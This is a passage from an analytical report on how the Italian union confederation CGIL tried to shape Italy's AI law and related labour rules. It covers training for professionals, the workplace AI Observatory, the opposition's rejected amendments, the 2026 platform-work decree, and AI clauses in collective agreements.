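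According to the technical report attached to the bill, professionals would pay for their own AI training and recover the cost through their fees. CGIL objected that this would burden the clients the bill was meant to protect, and that professionals with powerful clients might not recover the money at all. The bill also promised fair pay that would vary with the responsibilities and risks of using AI. CGIL asked who would set it and why the bill did not cite Law 49 of 2023 on fair pay. In 2024 CGIL complained that the provisions covered only members of professions with an official order, such as lawyers, and left out millions of others. A later amendment added trade associations to the training provision, but CGIL still doubted that orders and associations could meet such a large need for training.

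The 2026 decree gives professional orders six months to adapt their rules on training. It also ties fair pay to the risk class of the AI system, and the government has twelve months to add this to its pay parameters. This answers CGIL on method, but perhaps not very well, because the AI Act's risk classes measure danger to people's safety and rights, which may have little to do with how much skill or effort a job takes. For example, a lawyer who spends hours correcting a chatbot's draft contract is probably using a low-risk system.

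### The Observatory

CGIL liked the idea of an Observatory but thought it insufficient. In 2024 it asked for a separate negotiating table, where the government, unions and employers would discuss bargaining, working hours, training and industrial policy. In 2025 it asked who would sit in the Observatory and when it would start, and wanted seats for the most representative unions. It also wanted the Labour Ministry's guidelines on AI to be drawn up in the Observatory rather than through a public consultation, which it thought would limit the unions' influence.

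The ministry was already holding a consultation, which ran from 14 April to 21 May 2025, when CGIL made this request to the Chamber.

Two of CGIL's requests then gained wider support at the Consiglio Nazionale dell'Economia e del Lavoro (CNEL), a constitutional advisory body that includes unions and employers. CNEL's *Osservazioni e proposte in merito all'Osservatorio sull'adozione di sistemi di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which its assembly approved on 24 July, called for a balance between union and employer seats, with places for the self-employed. It also asked that the ministry draw up its guidelines within the Observatory and that the Observatory have a minimum of financial and operational autonomy. CGIL probably contributed to these proposals, since it had told Parliament that it took part in CNEL's working groups, and CNEL presented the text as the common position of the most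 representative unions and employers.

The ministry did not follow the proposal on the guidelines. Labour Minister Marina Calderone adopted them by Decree 180 of 17 December 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 90 contributions. The Ministero del Lavoro's *Linee guida per l'implementazione dell'Intelligenza Artificiale nel mondo del lavoro* (2025) describes them as non-prescriptive and mainly for small and medium-sized companies. Employers can disregard them unless another law imposes the same duty. The decree gives the Observatory no new money but makes it responsible for updating the guidelines, so CGIL's best chance of influence is over later versions.

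The law left the Observatory's membership to a ministerial decree, due within 90 days. According to *Nota di sintesi*, a December 2025 briefing, the labour minister chairs the Observatory. Below the minister are a steering committee of ministries and public authorities, an ethics commission under the priest Paolo Benanti, the social partners' council and several technical committees. The unions therefore sit with employers on the social partners' council, outside the steering committee. In April 2026 FIM-CISL was still calling for decrees that would let unions and employers take part.

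In October 2026, the council elected Francesco Maria Gennaro of UIL as its first president with more than 75% of the first-round votes, and a representative of Confindustria became vice-president (il Giornale, *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, Francesco Maria Gennaro, UIL, eletto primo presidente*, 2026). The council consists of 11 unions and 18 employers' associations, though CNEL had asked for a different balance. If each organisation had one vote and all of them voted, Gennaro received at least 22 votes, at least 11 of them from employers' associations.

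CGIL is the largest confederation, so it is presumably one of the 11 unions and may well have voted for him. UIL's general secretary, PierPaolo Bombardieri, said almost all the organisations in the national talks on representation and bargaining had agreed on the candidate. CGIL was in those talks, but Bombardieri did not name the exceptions.

The council can advise, but it does not appear to have the power to negotiate binding rules. According to the briefing, the Observatory is not merely consultative, and its functions are direction, monitoring and proposal. None of these functions lets the council impose an agreement on an employer or require a company to bargain. Its members could still use the meetings to prepare a national accord on AI, but they would have to sign it as unions and employers' associations, which they could do before the council existed.

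## What Parliament changed and what CGIL did next

Parliament rewrote much of the bill between 2024 and September 2025 but left the article on work unchanged. Opposition parties proposed most of what CGIL had asked for in July 2024, and the governing majority rejected nearly all of it. CGIL then pursued its demands through a later decree on platform work, while its unions negotiated over AI directly with employers.

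### Four versions of the text

The Chamber approved the Senate's version of the work article without changes, and the Senate had very probably left the government's wording unchanged too. In March 2025 the Senate's two rapporteurs, the members who guide a bill through committee, proposed changes to ten articles, but not to those on work and the Observatory, according to the minutes in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024). The law still contains all the phrases that opposition senators tried to replace in the work article.

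The Senate did change the provisions around the article on work. It added human oversight to the general principles in Article 3. It also wrote the supervisory roles of AgID and ACN into the bill, which made the separate authority CGIL wanted less likely.

The 2024 bill would have let the government create new crimes to protect interests that AI puts at risk. In the Senate, the rapporteurs limited this power to crimes based on missing safety measures, and only where the omission creates a concrete danger to life, safety or national security, so a biased shift rota would not qualify. But they also instructed the government to help people who claim damages for harm done by AI, for instance through rules on who has to prove what.

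The Chamber changed little that mattered to workers. It reworded the clause on the Observatory's funding without adding money. It also created a committee of ministers to coordinate publicly funded bodies that work on AI, including their training policies, but left out the labour minister, as the Senato della Repubblica's side-by-side text shows. When the bill returned to the Senate, the Democratic Party proposed adding the labour minister, but the Senate committees voted against it. The Senate then passed the Chamber's version unchanged.

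| What CGIL asked for | Did the text move towards it? | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion with unions before AI is used; from 2025, a prior agreement | No | None |
| A reference to union representatives in the information duty | No | None |
| Union membership or freedom in the work article's list | No | None |
| A better fit between Article 1-bis and the AI Act | No | None |
| Human supervision at the centre of the work article | Partly, through a general principle in Article 3 | Senate, March 2025 |
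| An independent AI authority | No; the text fixed the roles of AgID and ACN | Senate, March 2025 |
| Less delegation to the government | No; the text gained a further delegation, on training data | Senate, March 2025 |
| Penalties that protect workers | Mixed: fewer possible crimes, more help with damages | Senate, March 2025 |
| Union seats in the Observatory | No; the minister decides | None |
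| Public money for workers' training | No | None |
| Provision for professionals outside the official orders | Partly, on training | Senate, March 2025 |
| Ways to prevent and monitor sex discrimination by AI | No | None |

### The amendments on unions

Thirty amendments to the work article reached the Senate floor in March 2025, all from the opposition, according to the Senate's printed list. Several would have given unions a role.

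Four Democratic senators, Basso, Nicita, Irto and Fina, wanted employers to discuss AI with the most representative national unions before using it at work. The Greens and Left Alliance (AVS) wanted employers to hold discussions and obtain a union opinion before using AI to organise work or manage staff. The Democrats and Italia Viva, a small centrist party, each proposed that employers inform unions as well as workers. Both parties also wanted to add union membership to the list of forbidden grounds for discrimination.

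The Five Star Movement went into more detail than CGIL had. It proposed:

- six months' notice to workers and unions before a company replaces staff with AI;
- an elected workers' representative for AI risks, where a national collective agreement provides for one;
- a review every two years, under national agreements, of how AI affects workers' fundamental rights;
- a right for local union branches to sue over AI systems, with judges able to block unlawful data processing.

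The party also proposed deleting the word *integralmente* (fully) from Article 1-bis, which would have extended the information duty to systems in which a person takes part in the decision. This would have closed much of the gap CGIL complained about. Union representatives would have benefited too, because paragraph 6 of the same article entitles them to the same information.

None of these amendments would have required employers to reach an agreement with unions. Under the Democrats' text, an employer could have met the unions, heard their objections and installed the system the next day. The text was also clumsy because it applied to any use of AI at work and named national unions instead of workplace representatives. A bakery would apparently have needed talks with the big confederations before using a chatbot to draft its emails.

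On 11 March 2025 the rapporteur Rosa, of Fratelli d'Italia, opposed almost all the amendments to the work article and asked the sponsors to withdraw two others. Undersecretary Butti agreed on the government's behalf. The Senate minutes record no reason for their position. At the same sitting senators asked why the rapporteurs had rejected certain amendments to other articles and received brief answers, but nobody appears to have asked about those to the work article. Senators then proposed many of the same changes again on the floor, but the text the Senate passed on 20 March contains none of them.

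The refusal went beyond union rights. Senator Murelli of the Lega, a governing party, had urged the rapporteurs and the government to consider AI's use in preventing workplace accidents, but the rapporteurs and the government still opposed an amendment that would only have added workplace safety to the article's purposes. The majority seems to have wanted no changes to the article, regardless of who asked for them.

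In the Chamber, the Democratic deputy Andrea Casu proposed nearly the same text on prior discussion. The Chamber left the article unchanged, so this attempt also failed. AssoSoftware, an association of software companies, includes his proposal in its list of amendments, *Emendamenti Ddl IA AC 2316* (2025).

When the bill returned to the Senate, the rules allowed senators to reopen only what the Chamber had changed. AVS tried to insert prior discussion with unions into the article on economic development, which the Chamber had altered, and the Five Star Movement reintroduced its proposal for union lawsuits. The committees ruled both inadmissible. CGIL's memorandum of May 2025 therefore came at the last stage when Parliament could realistically have changed the work article. In it, CGIL asked for a prior agreement, two months after the Senate majority had refused even a discussion.

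### How much influence CGIL had

CGIL very probably influenced the opposition's amendments. Susanna Camusso, the Democratic senator who presented the party's main union proposals in committee in November 2024, had been CGIL's general secretary until 2019. The proposals came four months after CGIL's first memorandum and raised many of the same points. AVS wanted the article to mention the freedom to join a union, as CGIL had asked. Camusso and other Democrats proposed that AI "may support" staff management and that employers remain responsible for it, which addresses CGIL's complaint that the article seemed to put AI in charge.

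Other unions also had access. Annamaria Furlan, who signed some of the same amendments, had led CISL, which also wanted the bill to promote information, consultation and collective bargaining (CISL, 2025). A union may have supplied the identical texts filed by the Democrats and Italia Viva, but the two parties may instead have shared drafts, since they also filed identical amendments on health data and small businesses.

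Influence on the law itself is much harder to find. The best candidates are three changes that partly match what CGIL wanted.

The 2024 bill provided for AI training by the professional orders. On 11 March 2025 Basso and Senator Fregolent of Italia Viva asked why the rapporteurs opposed two amendments to this provision. Rosa replied that the provision specifically concerned the orders and that its wording did not fit other bodies. Nine days later the Senate passed a text that included trade associations and groupings of professional associations. The majority had evidently changed its mind, but it is unclear whose amendment made the change. CGIL may have had some influence, since its complaints had covered professionals outside the orders, but the associations themselves had at least as much reason to ask. CGIL remained unhappy with the result.

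The second change is a clause preserving the existing powers of two independent authorities, the Garante and the communications authority, AGCOM. The Garante's part was most likely in the government's bill from the beginning, because the article on authorities grew from three paragraphs in 2024 to five in the final law, and the two that the rapporteurs proposed adding are about other things. The Chamber added AGCOM in June 2025, in its role as national coordinator under EU rules for online services. No evidence supports crediting CGIL with either part. It had asked for independent bodies to gain resources and a larger role in AI, while this clause only stops them from losing powers they already had. The rapporteurs also opposed a Five Star proposal to name the Garante as an authority protecting fundamental rights under the AI Act.

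The most useful change for workers is human oversight. It came from amendments by the Democrats and Italia Viva, which their sponsors reworded at the rapporteurs' request. CGIL had asked for human supervision in July 2024, so it may have influenced the change. But the AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and senators aligning the bill with the Act would have come across the idea anyway.

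### The Democrats and EU rules

In June 2025, Deputati PD complained that the bill left out worker protection. It also credited the party with an amendment against obligations beyond those already set at EU level, a principle it called indispensable for avoiding extra burdens on development.

That amendment is almost certainly the Chamber's change to Article 16, which delegates rules on AI training data to the government. The change says those rules must create no further obligations in areas the AI Act covers. It has little to do with labour law, though it could matter in some cases, for example if a bank trained its own model on staff records and the government wanted to impose special duties on it. It does not stop Parliament from requiring employers to bargain.

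The clause that does cause trouble for CGIL is in Article 3, and the Democrats also helped to put it there. Under this clause, the law creates no new obligations beyond those in the AI Act. The reworded amendment that introduced human oversight contained an almost identical sentence. The Democratic version of the amendment listed Basso, Nicita, Irto and Fina, the four senators who had proposed compulsory discussion with unions.

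The Democrats supported both a general limit on new obligations, which passed, and a specific duty to consult unions, which failed. The law now contains only the limit, and an employers' association can quote it against CGIL's demand. The contradiction is mainly political, because a specific duty would normally prevail over a general clause in the same law. The rapporteur, Minasi of the Lega, had also suggested the rewording, and it is unclear whether the Democrats' original text included the limit.

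The Democrats were closer to CGIL on other points. Basso proposed an independent authority for AI and neurotechnology, and his party tried to delete the main delegation of powers to the government. He objected that the bill set detailed rules while also letting the government change them. The party also proposed a fund to improve workers' skills, but the Senate's budget committee found the proposal inadmissible because it breached the constitutional rule on covering new spending. CGIL's request for training money therefore faced a further obstacle that its requests about unions did not.

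### Platform work in 2026

After the law passed, CGIL called it a missed opportunity and continued to press its case in other areas of labour law. The clearest example is its memorandum of 13 May 2026 to the Chamber's labour committee on Decree-Law 62/2026. The decree-law, an emergency measure that took effect at once but needed Parliament's later approval, covered wages, hiring incentives and the exploitation of workers through digital platforms.

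The platform rules overlap with a 2024 EU directive on people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. The directive goes further on algorithms than the Italian AI law. It requires platforms to explain their automated monitoring and decision systems, have people oversee them, and inform and consult workers' representatives about important changes. It also makes it easier for workers to prove they are employees.

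CGIL (2026) argued that the decree tightened checks on workers' identity but ignored their rights to transparent algorithms and to protection from platforms arbitrarily cutting off their accounts. It also found the decree's information duties on algorithmic management inadequate, and noted that the decree left out a whole chapter of rights in the directive.

CGIL's comments on employment status were more mixed. The decree counts direction and control through an algorithm as evidence that a worker is an employee. CGIL accepted that this was compatible with the directive, but noted that the decree did not mention the platform's power to punish. A rider whose app gives her fewer deliveries after she refuses two orders could argue that this is a form of control, but a rule that named sanctions would make her case simpler. CGIL also wanted the decree to list the facts that trigger the presumption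 of employment, because a vague presumption leaves much of the argument to the courts.

CGIL was right that the decree was incomplete, but the criticism was perhaps a little early. As CGIL explained, Italy had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, normally through a separate legislative decree. Its complaint about procedure was stronger. Under the directive, governments should involve unions and employers in this work, and CGIL said the government had prepared the decree without any formal talks with them. CGIL had made a similar complaint about the AI bill's delegations.

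Even full use of the directive would not give CGIL the prior agreement it wanted in 2025. Workers' representatives would get only information and consultation, and only in platform work. A warehouse or call centre would be covered only if it organised its work through a platform.

The memorandum's pages on wages describe a problem that would also affect CGIL's demand on AI. CGIL wants a legal measure of how many workers each union represents, so that employers cannot rely on "pirate contracts", cheap agreements with unions that have little support. If Parliament required an agreement before the use of AI, a company that disliked CGIL's conditions could likewise look for a small, friendlier union to sign. The law would therefore also need a rule on who can sign for the workers, which CGIL's 2025 comments on the work article did not propose.

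### Agreements without a legal duty

CGIL's unions have bargained over AI without waiting for Parliament. The provisional contract for central government staff requires local bargaining when AI affects the quality of work or how services are organised. It comes closer to CGIL's aims than anything in the AI law.

For example, a benefits office that wants AI to sort claims by urgency would have to explain how this would affect workloads. It would then have to negotiate, because the sorting changes how the service runs. The unions could ask for a daily limit on the files each person checks. They probably would not have a veto, though, because Italian public-sector law lets an office act provisionally when local talks fail and further delay would harm its work.

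In the private sector, the dubbing contract and the joint committee on technology in banking both came before the government presented its bill. The committee gives unions a regular place to raise problems with the banks, which is useful but weaker than a right to an agreement before a system is put into use. Both industries also already had working national bargaining. Workers in small firms with no union representative get much less from bargaining, and CGIL's proposed duty would have made the most difference to them, provided the law also settled who would negotiate on their behalf.
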